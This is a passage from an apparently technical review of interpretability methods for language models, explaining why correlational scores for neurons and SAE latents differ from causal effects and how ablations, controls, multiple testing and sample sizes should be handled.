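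Geneticists don't have to worry about reverse causation, because a disease can't change the genotype a person has had since conception. But they still have to find out how a variant acts, and the obvious explanation can be wrong. The variants with the strongest known association with common obesity lie inside the gene FTO. *FTO Obesity Risk Variants Are Linked to Adipocyte IRX3 Expression* (2016) describes early experiments that seemed to implicate that gene. Fasting lowered its activity in the hypothalamus, a brain region that helps regulate appetite, and changing its activity there affected how much mice ate.

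The variants turned out to act on other genes. *The importance of considering regulatory domains in genome-wide analyses*, a 2022 review, reports that studies found no evidence that the variants change FTO's activity. The variants lie in a stretch of DNA that regulates two other genes, IRX3 and IRX5, and the review calls FTO a bystander. Mice without Irx3 weigh 25 to 30% less than normal mice, mainly because they have less fat.

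FTO also shows why an experiment on a unit can fail to establish mediation. Changing FTO affected how much mice ate, but the human variants don't seem to work through FTO. Similarly, setting a neuron to an extreme value may change a model's output even if the neuron's ordinary variation between prompts plays no part in the behavior. The indirect effect reduces this risk because it uses only values the neuron takes on real prompts.

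### Predicting the effect of an edit

In October 2026, Guo and colleagues examined how well correlational scores predict the effect of editing a model. They write H for all the activations at one layer on a prompt, F(H) for the output, and Δ(H) for the edit, the change the researcher makes to H. Steering adds the same Δ on every prompt. Ablating a latent subtracts the latent's contribution, so the edit is large on some prompts and zero on others.

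Intervention attribution estimates the effect of an edit from the gradient ∇F(H), which lists how much the output changes per unit of change in each activation:

α = average over prompts of Δ(H) · ∇F(H)

One backward pass per prompt, the same kind of computation used in training, gives the whole gradient. A researcher can then compute the attribution of every latent in the layer without editing them one by one.

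For example, Gemma 2 9B assigns "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". A correlational method selected 39 latents as relevant to this kind of question. Ablating the top-ranked latent hardly changed the probability. Ablating the 23rd-ranked latent raised it to 0.403, although that edit was only a quarter as large. The gradient closely predicted both results. Guo and colleagues chose this example after the fact to illustrate the difference, so it doesn't show how often such cases occur.

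### Why observed activations can't settle the question

Suppose units 1 and 2 always have the same activation X, and the output depends only on unit 2:

H = (X, X), F(H) = x₂

Unit 1 correlates perfectly with the output, but changing it has no effect on the output, so its attribution is 0. A linear probe that predicts the output from unit 1 has a slope of 1. If that slope measured a causal effect, raising unit 1 by 1 would raise the output by 1.

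More prompts would not reveal the mistake. Consider a whole family of possible models:

F(H) = x₂ + t(x₁ − x₂)

Since x₁ = x₂ on every prompt, the term with t is always zero, and all of these models give identical outputs. But adding 1 to unit 1 changes the output by t, which could be any number. If t is −5, the edit has a large effect in the opposite direction to the correlation.

Guo and colleagues prove the general version in the same way:

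1. Take the differences between the activations on all pairs of observed prompts. Let V be the set of directions that these differences span.
2. Choose a direction ζ at right angles to everything in V, and add ζ · (H − H₁) to the output function, where H₁ is the activation vector of one observed prompt.
3. This extra term is zero on every observed prompt, so every correlation, difference of class means and probe coefficient stays the same.
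4. The gradient changes by ζ, so the attribution changes by ζ · ū, where ū is the average edit. If any part of ū lies outside V, a suitable ζ can give the attribution any value, positive or negative.

The conclusion depends on the edit leaving V. In this study it almost always did, because the calculations compared only prompts with the same task, answer and length. No such group had more than 11 prompts, so V had at most 10 dimensions, while each token's activation vector had between 768 and 4,096 entries. A typical steering edit had more than 99.9% of its norm outside V.

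A much larger and more varied set of prompts could span every direction, and the proof would no longer apply. Even then, scores that examine one unit at a time would mix up the effects of units that rise and fall together. The proof also concerns only what a researcher can learn from activations and outputs. Anyone with the model's weights can compute the gradient and determine which member of the family the model is.

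### Three sources of error

To compare a correlation with an attribution, Guo and colleagues turn it into a prediction. They fit a linear probe to the unit's activation and multiply its slope by the average edit. The result is the probe-implied change, ρ. Its difference from the attribution splits exactly into three terms:

ρ − α = s + c − e

The Stein residual, s, appears when the output is a curved function of the activations. The probe fits a straight line across prompts, and the slope of that line can differ from the function's average slope at those prompts.

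The omitted-variable term, c, appears when the unit is correlated with other activations that affect the output. The probe's slope then includes their effects, but the edit leaves those activations unchanged. In the example of the two identical units, c is the whole error. It also covers edits at token positions that the probe doesn't use.

The edit-gradient covariance, e, is nonzero when the edit is largest on the prompts where the output is most or least sensitive to it. It is zero for steering, because steering makes the same edit on every prompt, but it can be large when a researcher ablates a latent that rarely fires.

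These small examples isolate one term each. The last column gives the exact average effect of the edit:

| Activations | Output | Edit | Probe-implied change | Attribution | Source of the gap | Exact effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 or 1 | x³ | Add 1 | 1 | 3 | Stein residual | 4 |
| (X, X) | x₂ | Add 1 to x₁ | 1 | 0 | Omitted variable | 0 |
| 0 or 2 | x²/4 | Set to zero | −0.5 | −1 | Edit-gradient covariance | −0.5 |

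In the bottom row, the probe happens to be exactly right, and the attribution is twice as large as it should be. The attribution extrapolates from the slope at x = 2, but the curve flattens on the way to zero. Attribution predicts the effect of an edit better than correlation only when the edit is small enough, or the output function close enough to linear, for that extrapolation to be accurate.

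### Results on four models

Guo and colleagues tested the predictions on GPT-2, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, using one SAE at one layer of each model. The eleven tasks included naming capitals, simple arithmetic and giving the last letter of a word, and the output was the log-probability of the correct answer. They chose latents on 7,063 prompts and evaluated them on 1,755 others. They scored latents with FDFI, which accounts for correlations between latents, and kept only those that passed a Benjamini-Hochberg correction at 5%.

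| Model | Latent-task pairs | Attribution as a share of the probe coefficient (median) | Gradient predicts the right sign of an ablation | Probe predicts the right sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 46 | 4.6% | 92% | 21% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 230 | 3.2% | 91% | 22% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 457 | 2.8% | 93% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23 | 3.2% | 97% | 35% |

The probe coefficient typically overstated the effect of steering by a factor of 20 to 40. Noise in the coefficients can't explain a gap this large. In simulations where the true coefficient equalled the attribution and only noise was added, the median ratio of attribution to coefficient was between 7% and 23%, and none of the 20,000 simulated medians was as low as the real one in any model. A latent with a low ratio can still be useful. Its activity correlates with that of many others, so its coefficient includes their combined effect, while steering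 changes only that latent.

The probe got the sign right less often than guessing would, mostly because a prediction of zero counted as wrong. The probe used only the last token of the prompt, and many latents never fire there, including those in 213 of the 548 latent-task pairs with a noticeable attribution. In another 331 pairs, both methods predicted a noticeable change, and they agreed on its sign in 217, or 66%. That is better than chance, but still poor for latents that had passed a strict statistical test.

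A probe on the average over all the prompt's tokens avoids the blind spot, but its predictions were still several times too large. Their sign differed from the attribution's in 16 to 54% of cases, depending on the model and on how the researchers computed the average.

Statistical significance was also a poor guide to which latent mattered most. In 28 combinations of model and task, Guo and colleagues checked whether each method ranked first the latent with the strongest response to steering. The FDFI statistic did so 4 times, compared with about 3.3 expected by chance. With small steering steps, attribution did so all 28 times.

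That perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because a gradient is by definition the effect of a very small change. Attribution did worse on larger edits. When the researchers steered each latent by its highest observed activation, attribution picked the strongest latent in 16 of the 28 cases. At five times that amount, it picked the strongest in only 5, and its predictions were off by more than half for 65 to 74% of latents. The ablation results in the table are better evidence, because ablations are edits of a realistic size.

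Guo and colleagues selected sets of up to ten latents by several rules, then ablated each set on prompts not used for selection. Ablating the sets with the highest attribution changed the answer's log-probability by 0.31 to 2.17 standard deviations on average, depending on the model, compared with 0.07 to 0.14 for the sets with the highest correlation. Attribution beat correlation in all 28 combinations and beat FDFI in 23, but the advantage over FDFI could be due to the choice of tasks.

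The comparison favours attribution because that rule directly selects sets with a large ablation effect. A large effect also isn't always useful. In the Turkish example, removing a latent made the right answer more likely, so a researcher looking for the source of that answer would not want to select that latent.

### How often strongly associated latents pass a causal test

The SAE experiment in *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (October 2026) measured how often an association predicts the right kind of effect, using two layers each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. For each latent, the paper identifies the next token that was most over-represented when the latent fired. It calls this over-representation enrichment, and keeps the 150 most enriched latents from each of the four layers. When a typical latent in this group fired, its token came next about 55 times as often as the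 token's overall frequency would predict.

The test removed each latent's contribution and measured how much the model's prediction error rose. A latent passed if the error rose significantly more where its token came next than elsewhere. Each latent had three matched controls from the same layer, with similar activity but a different associated token. The researchers chose latents on one set of articles and tested them on another.

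| Setting | Latents tested | Enriched latents that passed | Matched controls that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, layer 4 | 93 | 24% | 0% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 8 | 111 | 54% | 0% |
| Pythia-410M, layer 8 | 99 | 42% | 2% |
| Pythia-410M, layer 16 | 102 | 58% | 0% |
| All | 405 | 45% | 0.5% |

The control rate of 0.5% is low partly because it depends on a majority vote among the three controls. With one control per latent, the rate was 2%, about what chance would produce at the significance threshold. Enriched latents were far more likely to pass than controls under either method.

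Among the ten most enriched latents in each setting, 55% passed, only slightly more than among enriched latents overall. An earlier version of the experiment gave similar results, with 46% of the enriched latents and 7% of the controls passing. The researchers revised the procedure after seeing those results.

Another 191 of the original 600 latents could not be tested because their token was too rare in the test articles. Many of them were associated with the token "send" in "Townsend", which occurred 140 times in the selection data, all in one article, and never in the test data. If all 191 count as failures, the pass rate is 31%.

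The true share of latents with a specific effect may be higher than 45%, because the test could miss real effects. To check for this, the researchers used positive controls, which are edits that should pass the test. For each token, they computed the direction that most increases its score and removed that direction instead of a latent. The test detected 90% of these directions in the two Pythia-160M settings. In the two Pythia-410M settings, removing the direction damaged other predictions more than the intended one in 19% of cases at layer 16 and 93% at layer 8. Because the controls failed in these settings, the researchers could not use them to measure the test's sensitivity there.

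In the two settings with working controls, 40% of the enriched latents passed. The true share may be higher, because a latent probably has a weaker effect than a direction chosen for its effect, and weaker effects are harder to detect.

The researchers also activated the 405 latents where they were normally silent, and 65% made their own token more likely in the required way, including 100 that had failed the removal test. The activation test had no matched controls, so nobody knows how many unrelated latents would have passed it. In total, 30% of the latents passed neither test. A failure doesn't prove that a latent has no causal role, because other latents may compensate for its removal.

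### A truth probe that relies partly on unused signals

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found signals in a working probe that the model seems not to use. The probe detects whether a statement is true from the activations of Gemma 2 9B. The researchers instructed the model to answer deceptively when asked whether statements were true or false. They split the probe's direction into SAE latents and ranked the latents by how closely they aligned with the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. The two top-100 lists shared 12 latents, compared with 0.6 expected by chance, so a latent's alignment with the probe was related to its effect on the answer. But 88 of the latents on each list were missing from the other.

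They then ablated sets of 16 latents. Removing latents that ranked high on both lists changed the model's answer for 13% of statements. Removing latents that ranked high only for the probe changed it for 6%, and removing random latents changed it for 1%. Removing the probe-only latents shifted the probe's output by 24%, compared with 5% for the shared ones. Many of the probe-only latents therefore affect the probe's output but hardly affect the model's answers.

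The gap was smaller when Tiwari and colleagues ranked latents on one half of the data and ablated them on the other. Ablating shared latents then changed 12.2% of answers, and ablating probe-only latents changed 8.5%. The comparison also favored shared latents, because they were selected partly for their influence on the answer.

A better correlational score worked surprisingly well. The researchers chose another 16 latents by how much each contributed to the probe's output on actual statements, which depends on how strongly the latent fires as well as on its direction. Removing them changed 17.6% of the answers, more than removing the shared set of the same size, even though the researchers didn't use the model's sensitivity to choose them. Removing a latent that rarely fires can't have much effect, however well its direction matches the probe.

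On 800 statements, removing the shared latents turned 86 answers from "true" to "false" and only 4 from "false" to "true", without making the model more accurate. The latents evidently push the model towards answering "true". This is a narrower role than controlling truthfulness, which a name like "truth latent" would suggest.

### Choosing latents for steering

Researchers often choose which latents to steer with by looking at the text that activates them. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argue that this finds the wrong latents, because few of the latents that respond to a concept in the input also produce it in the output.

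They gave each latent two scores, both based on the 20 tokens that rank highest when the latent's direction is projected onto the model's vocabulary. The input score is the share of the latent's top activating tokens that are among those 20. For the output score, they amplified the latent on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and measured how probable those 20 tokens became. This is a small intervention that needs only one run of the model.

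Among 100 random latents from every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, high input scores were common in early layers and high output scores were common in late layers, but few latents had both. A latent in layer 8 responded strongly to the word "primary", but amplifying it had no useful effect at first, then made the model repeat the word "school". A latent in layer 22 had an input score of zero, but amplifying it moderately produced fluent text about a girl's messy hair.

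Dropping latents with an output score below 0.01 removed about 60% of them, and the remaining latents steered better. With a threshold of 0.9, the average number of concept-related tokens per generated text rose from about 0.5–0.6 to 1.1–1.4. Removing the same number of latents at random made no significant difference. The output score and this measure of success both depend on the tokens the latent promotes, so some agreement between them is expected.

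Arad and colleagues report that filtering made SAEs two to three times as effective on AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods. Much of this improvement comes from other differences between their setup and the benchmark's. At layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B, AxBench reported a score of 0.140 for SAEs. In Arad and colleagues' setup, SAEs scored 0.387 without a filter and 0.470 with one, a gain of about a fifth. The filter mattered more at layer 20, where it raised the score from 0.293 to 0.546.

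*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also found, across several tasks and steering methods, that choosing the latents with the highest statistical scores is not the best way to steer. Latents whose directions resembled that of a probe for the behavior often worked about as well as the highest-scoring ones. Feature splitting could explain this, since a statistical ranking may select only some of the latents that share a concept.

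The results for single neurons are similar. Kadir and colleagues ranked the individual dimensions of their selected attention heads. They call these dimensions neurons, although most screens use feedforward neurons. They ranked them first by information gain, which measures how much a dimension's activity reveals about whether the prompt is a request for a website's details or an arithmetic question, and then separately by how much ablation lowered the correct answer's log-probability.

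| Model | Do the two rankings have the same top neuron? |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | Yes |
| Qwen3-8B | No, but the same head |
| Qwen3.5-9B | No, and a different head |
| Gemma 4 E4B | No, but the same head |
| Gemma 4 E2B | No, but the same head |

Some of this disagreement may be noise, because the ablation ranking used only 120 examples and a single run per model. Correlation may still carry some information despite the four mismatches. Three of them were in the same head, although in the Qwen3-8B case the researchers had only one head to choose from.

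### When a correlation is enough

A correlation makes a causal role much more likely but doesn't establish one. In the Pythia experiment, 45% of the enriched latents passed the removal test, compared with 2% of single matched controls, so the odds of passing were about 40 times as high for the enriched latents. Someone looking for latents that affect a particular token would save a lot of work by starting with the enriched ones.

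Attribution can't always replace this first step, because it needs an output that is a single differentiable number, such as the log-probability of a known answer. Hallucination depends on whether a whole answer is true, so there is no obvious number to use. A researcher could use the log-probability of one specific wrong answer instead, but this would measure the causes of that answer, not of hallucination in general.

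Neurons can be used to detect a behavior even if they don't cause it, just as a thermometer can detect a fever even though cooling the thermometer doesn't cure the fever. The hallucination neurons can flag many wrong answers to trivia questions, although removing them barely changed how often models gave wrong answers in the later tests. A detector should be judged by its accuracy on the kind of prompts where people will use it.

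A unit that affects a behavior can also be a poor detector of it. In Qwen3-8B, the neuron with the largest ablation effect in the selected head detected requests for website details with an AUROC of 0.665, while the whole head reached 1.000. When Kadir and colleagues tested their detectors, without retraining, on internet records from another source, those based on whole heads kept an AUROC of at least 0.971 in all five models. Those based on the neuron with the largest causal effect fell below 0.5, which is worse than chance, in three of the models.

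## Can an intervention also mislead?

An ablation that only damages the model can make a unit look like the cause of a behavior. An ablation can also miss a real cause because another unit takes over the ablated unit's function. The value that replaces the unit's activation can determine the result.

### Ablating the wrong thing

Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, compared two ways of removing an attention head from GPT-2 small, which has 144 heads. Each of a layer's 12 heads produces 64 numbers. The layer joins these into one list of 768 and multiplies it by a matrix, which mixes the heads' outputs together. The correct ablation sets a head's 64 numbers to zero before the multiplication. An existing program that Huang was checking instead set 64 numbers to zero after it, which removes a little of every head's contribution without fully removing any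 head.

In the test task, the model read four words, then the first three again, and had to supply the fourth. Huang measured how much each ablation lowered the log-probability of the right word. Across the 144 heads, the two methods' effects had a correlation of only 0.057, and their top-five lists shared no heads. Two random lists of five would share none 84% of the time, so the faulty ablation gave almost no information about which heads mattered.

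A researcher can make the same mistake with neurons by zeroing an entry of the feedforward block's output y instead of an entry of the hidden layer h. Huang's code checks for this mistake by confirming that the edit changes only the chosen head's numbers and that undoing it restores the original output exactly.

### Values the model never produces

Setting a neuron to zero is not always a neutral change, because some neurons are never near zero. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, gave Qwen3-0.6B ten two-option questions about capital cities and selected 12 neurons whose removal lowered the margin, the model's score for the right option minus its score for the wrong one. Setting these 12 neurons to zero lowered the margin by 27%, while setting 12 random neurons to zero hardly changed it.

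But replacing the same 12 activations with their values from other capital questions, a method called resampling, changed the margin by about 1% at most. The activations were typically 2.53 and usually differed by only 0.12 between questions, so setting them to zero was a change about 20 times as large as their normal variation. It removed a nearly constant signal that the model relies on for all these questions, and there was no sign that it removed information about a particular country. The group would have passed several common checks, since zeroing it also lowered the margin by 24% on ten new questions.

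Resampling can also miss a neuron's role. If a neuron signals that a question is about capitals, its value will be much the same on every capital question, so swapping values between those questions will have little effect. Testing that role requires replacement values from questions about something else.

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, notes that zero is a more reasonable replacement for SAE latents, because they are normally zero. Increasing an activation can also take it out of its normal range. Gao and colleagues multiplied the activations of their hallucination neurons by up to three, which may have taken some of them out of their normal range.

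### General damage

Removing a unit that every task depends on will harm the behavior under study along with everything else. Huang tested for this after using half of the copying prompts to choose five heads. On the other half, removing one of these heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average, cutting its probability by about a third. The average drop was 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for random heads from the same layers, and none of the 1,000 random draws of either kind matched the selected five.

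Huang then removed the same heads while the model did simple addition. The log-probability of the right answer fell by about 0.27, only 0.139 less than it had fallen for copying. Random groups of heads showed a difference at least that large fairly often (p = 0.078). In a larger run with 500 prompts per task, the difference shrank to 0.056 (p = 0.274). The five heads clearly affect copying in GPT-2 small, but there is no good evidence that their effect is specific to copying. In DistilGPT2, a smaller related model, the selected heads passed the specificity test.

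Addition was a weak choice for an off-target task because GPT-2 small got none of the 200 sums right. A further drop in the probability of an answer the model never gives is hard to interpret. A better task would be one the model can do about as well as the main one.

Accuracy can also be a poor measure of an ablation's effect. It was 0% on the addition task, so an ablation couldn't lower it. On the copying task, where accuracy was 99.5%, an ablation could lower the right word's probability from 0.9 to 0.6 and leave accuracy unchanged.

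Interpretability researchers also look for circuits, which are sets of components that together produce a behavior. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) measured how specific circuits are to their tasks, using five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters and six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they took the 10% of units with the largest estimated effect. A task's circuit consisted of the units in this group for at least half of the prompts. They then removed each circuit and measured accuracy on new prompts from all six tasks.

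| What the circuit consists of | Share of a prompt's top units that belong to the task's circuit (median) | Extra accuracy lost when removing the task's own circuit instead of another task's |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and whole feedforward blocks | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Single neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 points |

The same heads and blocks mattered from prompt to prompt, but they mattered about equally for every task. In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components belonged to all six circuits, and 14 of them were feedforward blocks. The neuron circuits were much more task-specific but covered only a small part of what mattered on any one prompt. SAE latents in Gemma 2 2B behaved much like neurons.

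This specificity may not hold for short lists of neurons. The models have 229,376 to 350,208 neurons each, so by a rough calculation a typical neuron circuit in this study contains one or two thousand. Gao and colleagues selected about 35 in Gemma 3 4B.

### When a real cause looks idle

Suppose a model invents an answer 60% of the time if unit 1 or unit 2 is active, and 10% of the time if neither is. Both are active on questions about obscure musicians. Removing either unit alone leaves the rate at 60%, because the other is still active. A researcher who removes one unit at a time would conclude that neither matters, but removing both lowers the rate to 10%.

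Copying one unit's value into a question about a famous musician, where both units are inactive, can find them. This restoration test fails in a different case, though, when the behavior needs both units. The table gives the rate of invented answers for each kind of dependence:

| The behavior depends on | Remove one unit | Remove both | Restore one unit | Restore both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either unit (OR) | 60% | 10% | 60% | 60% |
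| Both units together (AND) | 10% | 10% | 10% | 60% |
| The sum of the two | 35% | 10% | 35% | 60% |

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) prove the general version in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*. Removing parts one at a time can't recover every part of an OR, and restoring them one at a time can't recover every part of an AND. Both methods recover every part of a sum. They recommend combining the two methods. In their experiments, ORs typically linked backup paths for the same function.

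Some automated searches permanently remove a unit if removing it makes no difference. In the OR example, such a search would discard the first unit it tests and keep the second, so the result depends on which unit it tests first. A gradient can miss both units. If the output is x₁ + x₂ capped at 1 and both units are at 1, a small change to either has no effect, so both gradients are zero.

Philosophers call the OR case overdetermination, and Mueller argues that it makes standard ablations systematically miss causes. In a related case, the second unit is inactive until the first one fails. Restoration then finds the first unit but not its backup, because the backup's normal value is zero. Yavuz notes that earlier studies found attention heads that take over when others are removed, and later layers that compensate for damage to earlier ones (the Hydra effect).

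Removing hallucination neurons may have had so little effect on factual answers in the later tests because similar neurons, which L1 regression left out, do the same job. A researcher could check this by removing the selected neurons together with the neurons most correlated with them, and comparing the effect with that of removing random groups of the same size. Testing every pair is impractical because Gemma 3 4B has about 61 billion pairs of neurons.

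A unit can also affect a second unit that affects the output, yet have no effect on the output itself. Mueller gives the example of a boulder that rolls towards a hiker. The boulder makes the hiker duck, and ducking saves the hiker's life, but the boulder doesn't save the hiker's life.

This matters for researchers who want to know how a model builds up a concept. An earlier study of Pythia-70M found a latent that helps continue numbered lists, but no latents leading to it. Mueller repeated the analysis, measuring effects on that latent's activation instead of on the model's output, and found a chain in which the first latents respond to individual numbers, the next to lists of numbers, and the last to increasing lists.

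### Several groups can each be enough

In 2026, the interpretability company Goodfire published an example in which Qwen3-32B answers a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar". Removing a group of 18 neurons changed the answer to "Simba", while removing 18 random neurons from the same layers did not. In a second experiment, Yavuz examined how many neurons such a change needs, using three smaller models and their own groups of 12 neurons.

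The questions had two steps, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. Yavuz copied the 12 neurons' activations from the simpler question of who the main character is. This made the model prefer the intermediate answer (Simba in this example) in 28 of 32 cases across the three models, while copying random neurons never did. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. The smallest subset that changed the answer had between one and eight neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer.

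Additive effects can explain this without backup units. If the right answer leads by 2 points and each of four neurons lowers the lead by 1.1, any two of them will change the answer. The effects in these experiments were close to additive, although a group's effect was somewhat smaller than the sum of its members' effects. Separate sufficient subsets existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the lead was below 4, but in only 4 of the 13 where it was larger. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the results, so this pattern needs confirmation. Even where no separate subset existed among the 12 neurons, there may have been one elsewhere in the model.

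Some of the effect also came from disruption. Copying in activations from an unrelated question removed 85 to 92% of the right answer's lead, about half as much as copying them from the matching question did.

Different methods can also find different circuits for the same behavior. When Li and Subramani estimated the units' effects in two ways, the resulting circuits of heads and blocks for the same task had an average Jaccard index of 0.23, where 1 means identical. Circuits for two *different* tasks, both found with the first method, overlapped more, with an index of 0.56.

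In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) traced where such instability comes from by studying circuits of connections between components in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B. In GPT-2 small, they could compute each connection's effect exactly, and its standard deviation across prompts was about half its mean. When they estimated the effects from gradients, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean.

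This variation matters less if the researcher only wants an average effect. With 100 prompts, a standard deviation of half the mean gives a standard error of 5% of the mean. But a cut-off determines which connections are in a circuit, so small errors can add or remove connections. When Méloux and colleagues repeated the search on bootstrap samples of the prompts, the average Jaccard index was 0.561. Two circuits of equal size with that index share about 72% of their connections.

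Changing the analysis settings had a larger effect. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, two circuits for the same task, with 10 and 28 connections, shared only three (an index of 0.086). On another task, circuits with six and nine connections shared one (0.071). These last two circuits were poor, since each gave a different answer from the full model on at least 69% of prompts.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average index is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples. The lists of hallucination neurons that Cavus and colleagues obtained, with averages of 0.45 to 0.69, would not qualify. In a related approach, *Certified Circuits* (2026) runs circuit discovery on random subsets of the data to guarantee a degree of stability.

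### Four different claims

"This neuron causes hallucination" could mean any of four things, and each needs different evidence:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The unit affects the behavior | On new prompts, changing the unit to a realistic value changes the behavior more than changing matched units does |
| It does so specifically | The effect is clearly larger than on other tasks that the model can do |
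| It is necessary | Without the unit, the behavior disappears or becomes much rarer |
| It is the only such unit | No other unit or group can produce the behavior without it |

In the OR example, either unit alone can produce the behavior, so neither is necessary. The neurons in the capital-city experiment contributed to the right answer, but apparently not through anything specific to the question. The last claim is practically impossible to prove, because a model has too many groups of neurons to test. A researcher can only report how many groups they tested and that they found no alternative.

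### Choosing controls

A matched control shows how much damage to expect from changing a similar unit. Controls for an SAE latent should match its layer, firing rate and size of activation, as in *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient*. Otherwise, a latent that fires on 20% of tokens may look more important than one that fires on 0.1% because removing it affects more tokens. For a group of neurons, each control group should have as many neurons in each layer as the group being tested.

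One random group isn't enough to show how much the controls vary. Huang could draw 1,000 sets of control heads without running the model again, by averaging the effects of heads already ablated one at a time. This shortcut doesn't work for groups removed all at once, because their joint effect may differ from the sum of their individual effects.

A positive control, a change that should alter the behavior, helps show how strongly a failed test counts against a unit. Suppose half of the candidate units really affect the behavior, and the test wrongly passes 5% of those that don't. If the test detects 90% of real effects, a unit that fails still has about a 10% chance of being a real cause. If it detects only 30%, that chance is about 42%, so failing is weak evidence against the unit. The positive control should have an effect about as strong as the effect expected from a unit.

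### Testing many units and stopping early

Interventions need the same correction for multiple tests as correlations do. Enkhbayar points out that measuring the effects of thousands of latents doesn't by itself solve the multiple-testing problem. If a researcher steers 100 irrelevant units at ten strengths each, about 50 of the 1,000 tests will have a p-value below 0.05 by chance. The correction must therefore count every combination of unit and strength.

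The correction is practical for a short list of candidates. Suppose a unit's average effect is a fifth of the standard deviation of its effects across prompts. Detecting it with 80% power takes about 196 prompts in a single test, 480 with a Bonferroni correction for 125 candidates, and 612 if each candidate is tested at ten intervention strengths.

A researcher may also check the results while an experiment is running and stop when they look good. Someone who applies an ordinary test at the 0.05 threshold after every 100 prompts, up to 1,000, has about a 19% chance of a false positive. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, addresses this with anytime-valid tests, which keep their error rate however often the researcher looks. One version works like a series of bets against the null hypothesis. The researcher starts with a capital of 1 and multiplies it after each prompt by

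1 + λ(B − m)

Here B is the prompt's score, between 0 and 1, m is the average score under the null hypothesis, and λ is the size of the bet, which can depend only on earlier prompts. For example, B could be 1 if ablating the unit harms the behavior more than ablating a matched control, and 0 otherwise. If the unit is no different from the control, m is 0.5. With λ = 0.4, the capital grows by 20% when B is 1 and shrinks by 20% when B is 0.

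Under the null hypothesis, these changes balance out on average, and the capital has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The researcher can therefore check after every prompt and reject the null hypothesis as soon as the capital reaches 20, with at most a 5% chance of a false positive. If ablating the unit does more harm than the control on 70% of prompts, reaching 20 takes about 50 prompts.

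Asiaee applied the method to circuits in GPT-2 small for a task where the model must complete a sentence with the right person's name. The test copied a circuit's activations from a normal prompt into a corrupted one and measured how much of the normal behavior returned. For a circuit of 13 heads, the method needed 102 prompts to confirm a recovery of at least 90%, while a simpler anytime-valid method that ignores how little the scores vary needed 1,875. But a circuit of only three heads recovered almost as much (96.4% versus 97.2%), so the result doesn't show that the other ten are necessary.

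The guarantee covers only the kind of intervention the researcher chose. Asiaee also compared a digit-recognition network with a simplified version that kept half of one layer's units. The two networks agreed 99% of the time when the test swapped about 10% of those units' values between images, but only 69% of the time when it swapped half of them.

Khera, in *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation*, combines this kind of test with control of the false discovery rate. Each latent gets an e-value, which measures the evidence against its null hypothesis much as the capital does in the betting test. The e-BH procedure sorts the e-values from largest to smallest and finds the largest k for which

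k-th largest e-value ≥ m / (kq)

where m is now the number of latents and q the target rate. It keeps the top k. As *Active Hypothesis Testing under Computational Budgets* (2025) notes, e-BH controls the false discovery rate however the tests depend on each other, whereas ordinary Benjamini-Hochberg needs further conditions.

The drawback is a high threshold. Khera tested 89 latents from GPT-2 small on the same name task at a target rate of 5%, and six passed. For six to pass, each needs an e-value of at least 297, and a latent passing alone would need at least 1,780. Five of the six had published interpretations that fit the task.

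Khera reports that knockoffs found none of the 89, but this doesn't show that knockoffs are the weaker method. They test whether a latent adds information about a label, while Khera's test measures whether removing the latent changes the output. Also, if the knockoff+ rule selects any latents at a target false discovery rate of 5%, it must select at least 20, so if Khera used that rule, it could not have returned a list of six.

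## How should a neuron screen be planned and reported?

A researcher should first choose the weakest correlation that would matter, because it determines how many prompts the screen needs. They should also decide on the analysis before seeing any scores, set some prompts aside for confirmation, and save most of the computing budget for interventions. The published report should state how many tests were run.

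### How many prompts to collect

Geneticists estimate the sample size from the share of a trait's variance that a variant explains. *Population Genomics of Cardiometabolic Traits*, which describes a consortium of British health studies, gives this approximation:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² / r²

Here r² is the share of variance explained, z₁ is the z-score that a result must exceed, and z₂ sets the power. For 80% power, z₂ is 0.84, because a bell curve centred 0.84 above the threshold has 80% of its area above it. At the genome-wide threshold of 5 in 100 million, z₁ is 5.45, so n is about 39.6/r²:

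| True correlation | Independent prompts needed |
|---|---|
| 0.20 | 990 |
| 0.10 | 3,960 |
| 0.05 | 15,800 |
| 0.02 | 99,000 |

Halving the correlation that a screen must detect quadruples the number of prompts it needs. The number of units tested has much less effect. For the 348,160 neurons in Gemma 3 4B, the Bonferroni threshold is 1.4 in 10 million. Detecting a correlation of 0.10 at that threshold takes about 3,720 prompts, only 6% fewer than a screen of a million units would need.

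These figures assume independent prompts. With five paraphrases of each question and a design effect of 3, the 3,960 prompts become about 11,900.

The balance of the labels also matters. If the two groups' average activations differ by d standard deviations, and a share p of the answers are hallucinated, a weak correlation is approximately

r = d × √(p(1 − p))

With d = 0.2, the correlation is 0.10 when half the answers are hallucinated but only 0.06 when a tenth are. The unit separates the groups equally well in both cases, but the unbalanced set needs about 11,000 prompts. Geneticists have the same difficulty with rare variants, which explain little of a trait's variance even when each copy has a large effect.

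### What a second stage buys

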